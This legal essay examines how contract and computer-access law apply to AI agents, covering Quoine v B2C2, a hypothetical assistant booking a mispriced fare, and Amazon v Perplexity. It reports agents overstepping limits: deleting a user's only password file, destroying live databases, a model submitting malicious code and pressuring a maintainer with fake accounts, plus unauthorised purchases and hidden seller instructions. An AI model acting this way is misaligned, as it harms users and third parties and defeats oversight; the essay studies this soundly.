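The majority found that Boonen was not. He had set the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might come about. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call urgently. The majority held that the email showed only what he knew after the trades. They also thought that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would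 not have reacted that way.

They also gave a separate reason for rejecting the common-law defence. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms.

### Lord Mance looks to the trade itself

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term. He would still have allowed Quoine to undo the trades under the more flexible rules of equity, because anyone who saw them would have known at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. He considered Boonen's email the best evidence of this.

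He thought the majority's approach required the impossible, because Boonen would have had to foresee the events of that night or believe that any trade at his deep price would be a mistake. People normally recognise a pricing error by comparing the price with the market at the time of the trade, which neither test takes into account. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the going rate will see the mistake.

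Lord Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known the circumstances. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them should not bind people to the results of an obvious malfunction. He also gave the example of a mouse eating through the cable carrying the price feed, where nobody would be to blame but the other side would still receive an enormous windfall.

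His reasoning relies on B2C2 having recognised the error as soon as it saw the trades, so he could be confident that it would have done so when they were made. He left open what should happen if a party ought to have recognised an error but might not have.

The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, and an exchange can write a right of cancellation into its contracts. But Fu, in *Algorithmic Contracts*, points out that customers usually have to accept the exchange's standard terms. A customer whose own software failed would have had little chance of negotiating such a right beforehand.

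Lord Mance's test is easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market rate but harder when it is one and a half times, because a real shortage might explain the smaller difference. Undoing a trade can also harm people who have relied on it. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that this should prevent a reversal, but Lord Mance accepted that a court might refuse one to protect an innocent buyer. Fu notes that German law can compensate the party who justifiably relied on the contract.

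The majority's test is useful for identifying a party who set out to exploit mistakes, but less useful for deciding whether a party who did nothing wrong should keep a windfall from a mistake, which was the real dispute in *Quoine*.

### A purchase that nobody programmed

Suppose an airline's pricing system fails at three in the morning and offers a £590 return flight to Lisbon for 59p. While Ana is asleep, her assistant finds the fare, writes "probably a pricing error, buy before it is corrected" in its log, and buys the ticket. The airline discovers the sale at breakfast time and wants to cancel it.

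Under the majority's test, a court would look for a programmer who meant to exploit such errors, and it would probably not find one. The developers trained a general model and may never have thought about air fares. Ana asked only for a trip under £600. The sale would therefore probably stand. On Lord Mance's approach, the airline would have a good case, because almost any traveller who saw the fare would know it was wrong.

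The Singapore Court of Appeal limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, argues that the decision leaves a gap for software that can respond differently to the same input. His example is a neural network that sets an offer price for a share by multiplying inputs, such as the current price and trading volume, by numbers called weights and combining the results. If the network keeps adjusting its weights as it encounters new data, it may offer different prices on Monday and Tuesday for identical inputs.

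Many networks stop learning before anyone uses them. Tan treats these as deterministic because, in theory, the same input will always produce the same output. But the majority's test is no easier to apply to them. The judges could work back from the program to Boonen's state of mind because he had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why. A network with fixed weights might buy the 59p ticket every time without anyone having decided that it should.

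Even with conventional software, it can be hard to identify the programmer whose state of mind counts. Fu reports Low and Mik's observation that complex programs usually have many programmers, who follow instructions from employers or clients. Many companies also buy their software ready-made. Boonen was unusual because he both wrote B2C2's software and made its business decisions.

### Looking to the person who deployed the agent

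One solution is to consider what the user knew, rather than what the programmer knew. The majority's reasoning is consistent with this, because it mentions the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. Low and Mik similarly distinguish the technical work of writing a program from the commercial choices about how to use it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a similar approach to deceit. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce suggests that a person is liable for an AI system's false statements either if she knew enough about the limits within which it made them and intended others to act on the statements, or if she was reckless about whether they were true.

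This approach is fair to Ana, who did not know that her assistant would find a mispriced ticket, but it also rewards people for knowing as little as possible. A trading firm that told an adaptive agent to make money and never asked how could keep the profits from every error the agent exploited.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a more serious example. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false statements bring in more money. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements to attract investment is a crime. But no employee read the messages, so a prosecutor may struggle to prove that the company knew about them or unreasonably took the risk. The Law Commission explains that the test is whether the relevant person, rather than the AI system, had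 the required knowledge.

Test results could make it harder to plead ignorance. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that negligence cases about machine-learned software will focus on the data its developers gave it and how they tested its outputs. If a trading firm's tests showed that its agent sought out pricing errors, and the firm used it anyway, a court could reasonably conclude that the firm meant to profit from them. Ana did no testing. The company behind her assistant may have known about the habit, but a court would need a further reason to treat the company's knowledge as hers.

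### Treating the system's information as relevant

Another approach is to count what the assistant had recorded. It noted the error in its log before it bought the ticket, so no one would need to search for a programmer's earlier thoughts. Chopra and White's proposal to treat programs as legal agents would have a similar effect, since what the assistant learned could count as Ana's knowledge. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reaches a related position without making software a legal person. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, based partly on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies of their own.

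It is hard to decide what counts as the system's knowledge. The assistant may have stored the airline's usual fare without using it, and a log may be an inaccurate record of what led to the purchase. Tan calls neural networks black boxes because people can see the inputs and outputs but not why each input was given its weight.

Companies might also stop keeping logs that could be used against them. Courts can already discourage this in negligence cases. Mandagere explains that if a defendant's breach of duty has made something difficult to prove, a court may interpret the evidence in the claimant's favour. The Taskforce suggests this could apply to a developer who should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. A similar rule for contracts would remove much of the benefit of keeping no log.

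A court could use the log only to establish what information was available, and then ask what a reasonable person with that information would have realised. This would avoid the question of whether software knows anything.

### Using an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, defend an objective standard more generally. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that the law either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care, whatever they intended.

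One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to apply this test to a chatbot. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing the system.

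Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually thought. If people could be punished for innocent errors, they might be afraid to speak or act. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no fear and no liberty to protect. They add that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower the duty of care a person owes. If someone's AI agent makes a contract for her, she cannot object that she did not know what the agent was doing.

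Ayres and Balkin's approach fits unilateral mistake well, though they do not discuss it. Contract law already judges people's intentions mostly by how their words and conduct would appear to a reasonable person. An objective standard would help the airline in the case of the 59p ticket, for much the same reason as Lord Mance's test, and would also cover the case he left open.

It works less well in criminal law. The company in the Law Commission's example may have been careless in letting an AI system write to investors unsupervised, and that could justify making the company compensate them. Convicting its directors of knowingly deceiving investors is harder to justify, because they could lose their liberty. Foreseeability is also a vague limit for adaptive software. The Law Commission observes that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected", so almost any harm could count as foreseeable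 if a court described it broadly enough.

### What a court would need to decide

A court would first need to separate the airline's claim from Ana's complaint about the late flight. An objective standard suits the airline's claim because it protects an outsider who cannot know what Ana was thinking, but it would be a poor way to decide what she permitted. A late arrival is a foreseeable result of a request that gives no arrival time, so a court that presumed she intended foreseeable results would reject her complaint without considering what she meant.

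It would then have to decide how much the imagined reasonable person knows. Ana had looked at no fares when she went to bed, while the assistant had found dozens, nearly all above £400. A person with only Ana's knowledge might think 59p was a promotional offer, but someone who had also seen the search results would recognise the mistake. If Ana benefits from the assistant's search, it is fair to judge the purchase by what the search found.

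The court would also need to decide which period counts. The majority's answer in *Quoine* adapts well if the period runs from Ana's request until each purchase. If she reads a draft itinerary at noon, sees the late arrival and lets the assistant continue, that is good evidence that she accepts it. Anything she learns after a purchase can be relevant only to later purchases.

The relevance of Ana's reaction the next morning is harder to judge. The majority gave little weight to Boonen's email because he wrote it after the trades, while Lord Mance treated it as evidence of what Boonen would have realised earlier. On Lord Mance's approach, Ana's dismay at her itinerary could help to show that she would have refused the late flight. But he used a hypothetical reaction only as a reason to undo a transaction, so his approach does not support treating a prediction that someone would agree as permission.

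## Whether permission to pursue a goal covers the steps the software picks

The judges in *Quoine* could trace every trade to a price that Boonen had typed in. Ana, however, gave the assistant only a goal, and it chose the steps, including which flight to book. Whether she permitted the booking depends on how far her permission to pursue the goal extends to those steps.

### From a price rule to a planning loop

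A stop order assigns exactly one act to each price. If p is the share price, Ana's order is the function

f(p) = sell 100 shares if p ≤ £50, otherwise wait.

Nobody knows whether the order will take effect tomorrow, because that depends on tomorrow's price. But anyone who learns the price can work out what the order requires.

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. It reads the goal, makes a plan, calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the result and revises the plan before acting again. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for one turn of this loop. In a slightly simplified form, it is

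(rₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | g, Hₜ, oₜ).

Here g is the goal, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and Hₜ is the record of earlier steps. The model π uses these to produce reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ. The sign ~ means the model draws them from a range of possible outputs, some more likely than others. The result of the action becomes part of the next observation.

Ana supplied only g. Her booking might have gone as follows.

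| What the assistant did | What it learned | What it chose for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to start with flights | Nothing yet | To fly, and not to look up the conference programme first |
| Searched for flights out on 12 May and back on 14 May | Dozens of fares | The search site, the airport and travelling on the opening day |
| Removed fares above £600 and compared the rest | A shortlist | How much weight to give price, comfort and arrival time |
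| Opened the £560 fare | The ticket was non-refundable | To keep considering it |
| Looked for a refundable version | It cost £680 | To give up the refund, not ask for more money |
| Paid | A confirmation | To buy now, without showing her the itinerary |

Most of these choices are harmless on their own, but early ones affect later ones. If the assistant had opened the programme first, it would have had the time of the opening session in its record when it compared flights.

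### Why the code and the limits do not settle the outcome

Ana could read all the assistant's code and still not know which flight it would book, because the code mostly passes text between the model and its tools. The choices come from the model's weights, and nobody can inspect those to find a rule about arrival times. Developers also often set a model to choose its output partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions.

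With five reasonable options at each of six steps, the assistant could take 5⁶ = 15,625 different routes. The £600 cap rules out some of these, but it doesn't determine which of the others the assistant should take.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by giving agents each incomplete computer task three times. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents succeeded at least once on 39.9% of tasks but all three times on only 11.0%, so on roughly 29% of tasks the same request sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

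Unpredictability alone does not put a step outside Ana's permission, since she could not have predicted which flight Ben would choose either.

### How often agents go beyond the request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Overeager Coding Agents* whether programming agents stay within the scope of harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains project files, junk and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

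Qu and colleagues used the benchmark's 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs of four agent products with six models. They counted a run as "overeager" if the agent changed something, or read sensitive data, without express or implied authority. The average rate was 10.8%. The product mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing.

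Claude Code overstepped less often when requests stated what the user had consented to. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared requests that included this statement with otherwise identical requests that did not. With the model GLM-4.6, Claude Code's overeager rate was 0.0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. The rates may be somewhat high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, the automatic scoring had missed no violations, but about a quarter of those it had flagged were false alarms.

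*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also found agents across several products and models acting on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope when harmless instructions left out details.

Real incidents have been more serious. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the company PocketOS's live database and its backup in 2026.

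In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test (*Incident Report*, 2026). The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed.

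AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary use. Follow-up experiments by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, are more informative about the cause. They recreated the test in simulation, where Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An agent can therefore answer correctly when asked about a limit and still cross it, so better interpretation of requests would not be enough to prevent such steps.

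### Whether agents ask or guess

Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others, the goal, the background information or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), in 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of its restrictions.

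| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that the obvious way to finish a job can break a rule the user left out. This isn't disobedience, since nobody told the agent the rule. An agent could avoid the problem by asking, but across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in only 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

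Agents received no replies to their questions in the tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of full answers by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the results for the complete version of the task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. This may be because an agent can't proceed without a goal but can finish a task without noticing that a restriction is missing. Ana's unstated arrival time is like a missing restriction, because the software can complete the booking without it.

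Models also differ in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. By then, an assistant booking travel may already have paid for the flight. Earlier research reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

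### Whether purchases follow the buyer's preferences

Shopping agents are good at following explicit requirements. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked agents to choose among eight products on a page. When the request specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models they tested made almost no mistakes.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, found the same with price limits. They gave 16 models descriptions of clothes and hotels, based on real shoppers' reviews, and told them to buy without troubling the user unless necessary. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the user's limit, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases.

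The agents handled softer signals much worse. They still bought an item in 89% of cases when told it was a poor match for the shopper's taste. When Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to play the shopper and say how far they would let the agent go, only 29% of the answers for such items allowed an automatic purchase.

The wording of the user's general instruction strongly affected whether the models booked non-refundable hotels automatically. They held back in 81% of cases under the most cautious wording and in 10% under the most permissive. Ana's instruction did not mention caution, so her assistant's decision to accept a non-refundable fare may have depended on general wording chosen by the company behind it.

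Features of the shop also influence which products agents choose. Allouah and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash no preferences, then randomly varied each product's position, labels, price and reviews. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. A routine update to Gemini shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top.

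A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance of an agent choosing a product from a baseline of 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The shop's "Overall Pick" label raised it from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude and 42.6% with Gemini. Sellers' wording had a less consistent effect. Having another model rewrite one product's description raised that product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, but three-quarters of the individual rewrites had no statistically significant effect.

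Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Each invented customer wanted certain items and amenities, and the Microsoft-led team scored a purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value to the customer of getting everything she wanted, F is 1 if she got it all and 0 if anything was missing, and P is the price. With the three best-matching businesses in front of them, agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. But customers did worse when their agents had 100 search results to consider instead of three. The total fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

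The agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, often without waiting to compare it with later ones. Some businesses made false claims about awards or hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while several weaker models gave the dishonest businesses more of their customers' money.

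A preference for the first option can harm the buyer only if the options differ, and the harm depends on how large a difference the preference can outweigh. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured this for headphones. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for price-sensitive models, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price. On a £560 fare, 3.2% is about £18 and 14% is about £78.

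These findings mainly concern how well agents choose, which is separate from what they are permitted to choose. If Ben bought the first suitable ticket on the page, Ana could call him lazy, but he would still have had her permission to buy a ticket. She would have a stronger complaint if a label or a seller's wording led the assistant to ignore something she said she wanted.

### Who decides what the imaginary user wanted

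To judge an agent's action, testers need to know what the user wanted, and in most of these studies they decided it themselves. Huang and colleagues judged agents against the complete version of each task, even when the agents had not seen it. Qu and colleagues set the boundary of each request in advance, and accept that their method cannot handle boundaries that nobody can list beforehand. Bansal and colleagues gave each customer an exact value in dollars. Allouah and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring what influenced the agents' choices, because shopping has no single "right" product.

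This is reasonable for clear cases, since hardly anyone would want an agent to delete their only copy of a password. But it leaves out users who had not formed a view, like Ana with the non-refundable fare. A benchmark that scores every action as right or wrong has no category for such cases. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) adds that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people in general, and that a model's choice of product does not show how much a person would benefit from it.

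Shimizu and colleagues came closer by asking people, though their participants played other shoppers and did not spend their own money. The participants often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when the item suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, participants withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers.

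Yan's experiment has the opposite difficulty. Participants approved many of the actions that Yan had classed as going beyond the request. Some probably approved by mistake, but others may have been happy to permit the action once they saw it, and the results do not distinguish between these cases.

### How far permission for a goal extends

The tool view treats every step as the user's own act, so permission for the goal covers every step. By that reasoning, a person who asked Sonnet 4.6 to tidy her files would have permitted more deletions by using Claude Code than by using OpenHands, even though she wanted the same thing and typed the same words.

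The agency view, under which permission to pursue a goal covers incidental steps, fits the clear cases much better. It allows software to delete junk while tidying a folder, but not to deceive a stranger while solving a test puzzle. It gives less guidance when reasonable people disagree, as Shimizu and colleagues' participants did about automatic purchases.

The experiments support using explicit limits to control agents. Models almost always respected a stated price ceiling, and they overreached less when the request spelled out its scope. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason to enforce such limits outside the model, and AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The experiments are also a reason not to treat everything within the stated limits as permitted, because agents regularly broke restrictions that the user had but did not state.

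If authorisation follows what the user meant, an assistant needs to learn what each person would allow. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 30 to 40 of a participant's answers about whether to allow an automatic purchase, and it typically predicted 79% of that person's other answers, better than any general setting they tried. But it did not carry over between kinds of purchase for the one participant who judged every case. It scored about 0.3 when trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse, compared with more than 0.8 when trained and tested on the same kind. Ana's assistant therefore could not safely infer her attitude to non-refundable flights from the way she buys shoes.

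The participants' reluctance to allow automatic purchases is a reason to require separate approval for each one, at least as a starting point. They chose "confirm first" in about half of their answers, while the models asked for confirmation in only 4% of cases. When Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short list of a participant's rules, the models asked in 32% of cases and made fewer unauthorised purchases. Even then, the most careful model bought automatically in 11% of cases where the participant had not allowed it, and the least careful in 48%. If Ana wants to see every flight before she pays for it, the payment system has to require her approval, because she cannot count on the assistant to ask.

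## Whether a user can authorise software to act inside another company's service

When Ana's software assistant books a flight on an airline's website, it uses her account and the airline's computers. She can give it her password and let it pay with her saved card. But the airline may not want software agents on its site, and it is unclear whether her permission alone entitles the assistant to use it.

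The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, explained in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016) why someone may need two permissions. In the court's example, a woman lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box, and he arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank throws him out and bans him. Having her key doesn't entitle him to return, because he needs her permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building.

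Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. Facebook users gave it their logins, and it caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that Facebook could withdraw Power's access even though users had willingly shared their logins, and that Power broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing. The CFAA is the main American anti-hacking law, and both companies and prosecutors can bring cases under it. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents until Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity.

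### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon when the user asks. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the parts communicate:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
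2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries out that step on the page, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's computer, although Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's steps. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

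Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. It repeated this after the release and tried to block the Assistant. The companies also disagreed about the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use the string to show when the Assistant was active. Perplexity refused, and Amazon said openly that it would use this information to block the Assistant.

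### From the injunction to the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to FindLaw, she thought Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

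Three judges heard the appeal in June. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. If the judges had adopted this one, Perplexity would have closely resembled the friend at the bank.

On 4 August, a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction against Perplexity, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

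### Why the judges held that the user does the accessing

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes companies. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon's computers.

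The Ninth Circuit took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a US Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who had searched a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. It described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or folder. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the user enters Amazon's system through her browser, while Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends instructions.

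*Power Ventures* was harder to distinguish, because Facebook's users had also given permission. The judges said most of the analysis in that case concerned authorisation. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the earlier court had assumed with little discussion that Power accessed Facebook's servers. The judges also considered a 2022 district court case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers.

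| Software | Who contacted the website's servers? | What the software did | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Power's own systems | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Power was liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop |
| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser | Collected data already on the user's computer | The court declined to extend liability to it |
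| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser | Navigated the store and shopped, with instructions from Perplexity's servers | Perplexity is probably not liable |

A tool cannot break the law itself, but calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who was using it. A Comet user might not touch the page at all while Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant around Amazon's store. This differs from a locksmith telling a customer over the phone how to open her door, where the locksmith has not entered the house and the customer turns the lock herself. The judges decided the question mainly by looking at which computers communicated with Amazon's.

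The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have been guilty of helping it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

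The Californian claim failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and also covers causing access, but the judges held that it still concerns the person who accesses the service or causes access, and again identified that person as the user.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, because they found that Perplexity probably never entered the website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they did not consider whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss the CFAA requires. The ruling therefore does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal.

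The judges also left open claims under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Such claims can succeed, as one did in LinkedIn's dispute with the company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ's collection of publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access "without authorisation" under the CFAA. But according to Ropes & Gray, the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a consent judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

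This creates a risk for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for Perplexity's customers if they are the ones accessing Amazon. One obstacle to a hacking claim against them is that customers are normally entitled to enter their own accounts, and *Van Buren* makes it harder to treat misuse of permitted access as a crime. A contract claim would be simpler. If an airline's terms ban software agents, Ana could break them by sending her assistant to the website, even though she validly authorised it to spend her money there.

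### Agents that run elsewhere or need less direction

Some agents browse from the developer's own servers, so they can keep working after the user closes her laptop. If Ana's assistant works this way, the airline receives requests from the developer rather than from her computer, which makes her case closer to *Power Ventures*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that such agents carry more legal risk. A court would still have to decide whether the developer had authorisation. Under *Power Ventures*, Ana's permission would probably not be enough once the airline had told the developer to stop.

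It is odd that so much depends on this difference, because Ana could make the same request in either design, the developer's servers could choose the same steps, and the airline could object just as strongly. The route between the computers is a poor test of whose permission ought to count, though it may be a sensible test for a law against breaking into computers.

The ruling may also not extend to agents that act more independently. The judges noted that the Assistant relied on the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. If Ana tells an assistant in January to arrange all her conference travel for the year, and it enters an airline's website in May without her knowledge, the airline could argue that she was no longer the one accessing its computers. But the developer does not necessarily gain control when Ana gives less direction, and it may not know about the trip either.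 The judges declined to say how much control would make a developer the one who accesses a website.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended heavily on how Comet communicates, so new evidence on that point could change the result.

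### Amazon's case for control

Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before it filed the complaint. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon says that agents that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Amazon compares them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

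The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app runs its own shop front, while Muse uses the customer's existing Amazon account. Using Muse is more like asking a neighbour to collect a takeaway order. A restaurant can normally refuse to serve the neighbour too, but refusing would seem unreasonable unless it had some complaint about his behaviour.

Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that passwords and payment methods are held in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them. A shop has good reason to want to know when software is using an account, because a thief's program and a customer's assistant may behave similarly.

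Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. In the Perplexity case, it argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product. Experiments on shopping agents give this worry some support, since a product's position on the page can sway which product an agent buys. But the judges found the evidence of harm to Amazon weak, reasoning that customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience. Perplexity said Amazon's real concern was that shoppers would see fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputed.

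### The case for letting users choose their tools

Websites do not usually choose which browsers their customers use. A blind customer can have a program read a shop's pages aloud, and another customer can have her browser fill in a form, without asking the shop. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, argues that computer crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. It also welcomed the ruling as protection for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

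The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose technical account of Comet the judges adopted, says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers that make useful tools. Amazon might have a motive to do this if an agent that searched several shops made its customers more likely to buy elsewhere.

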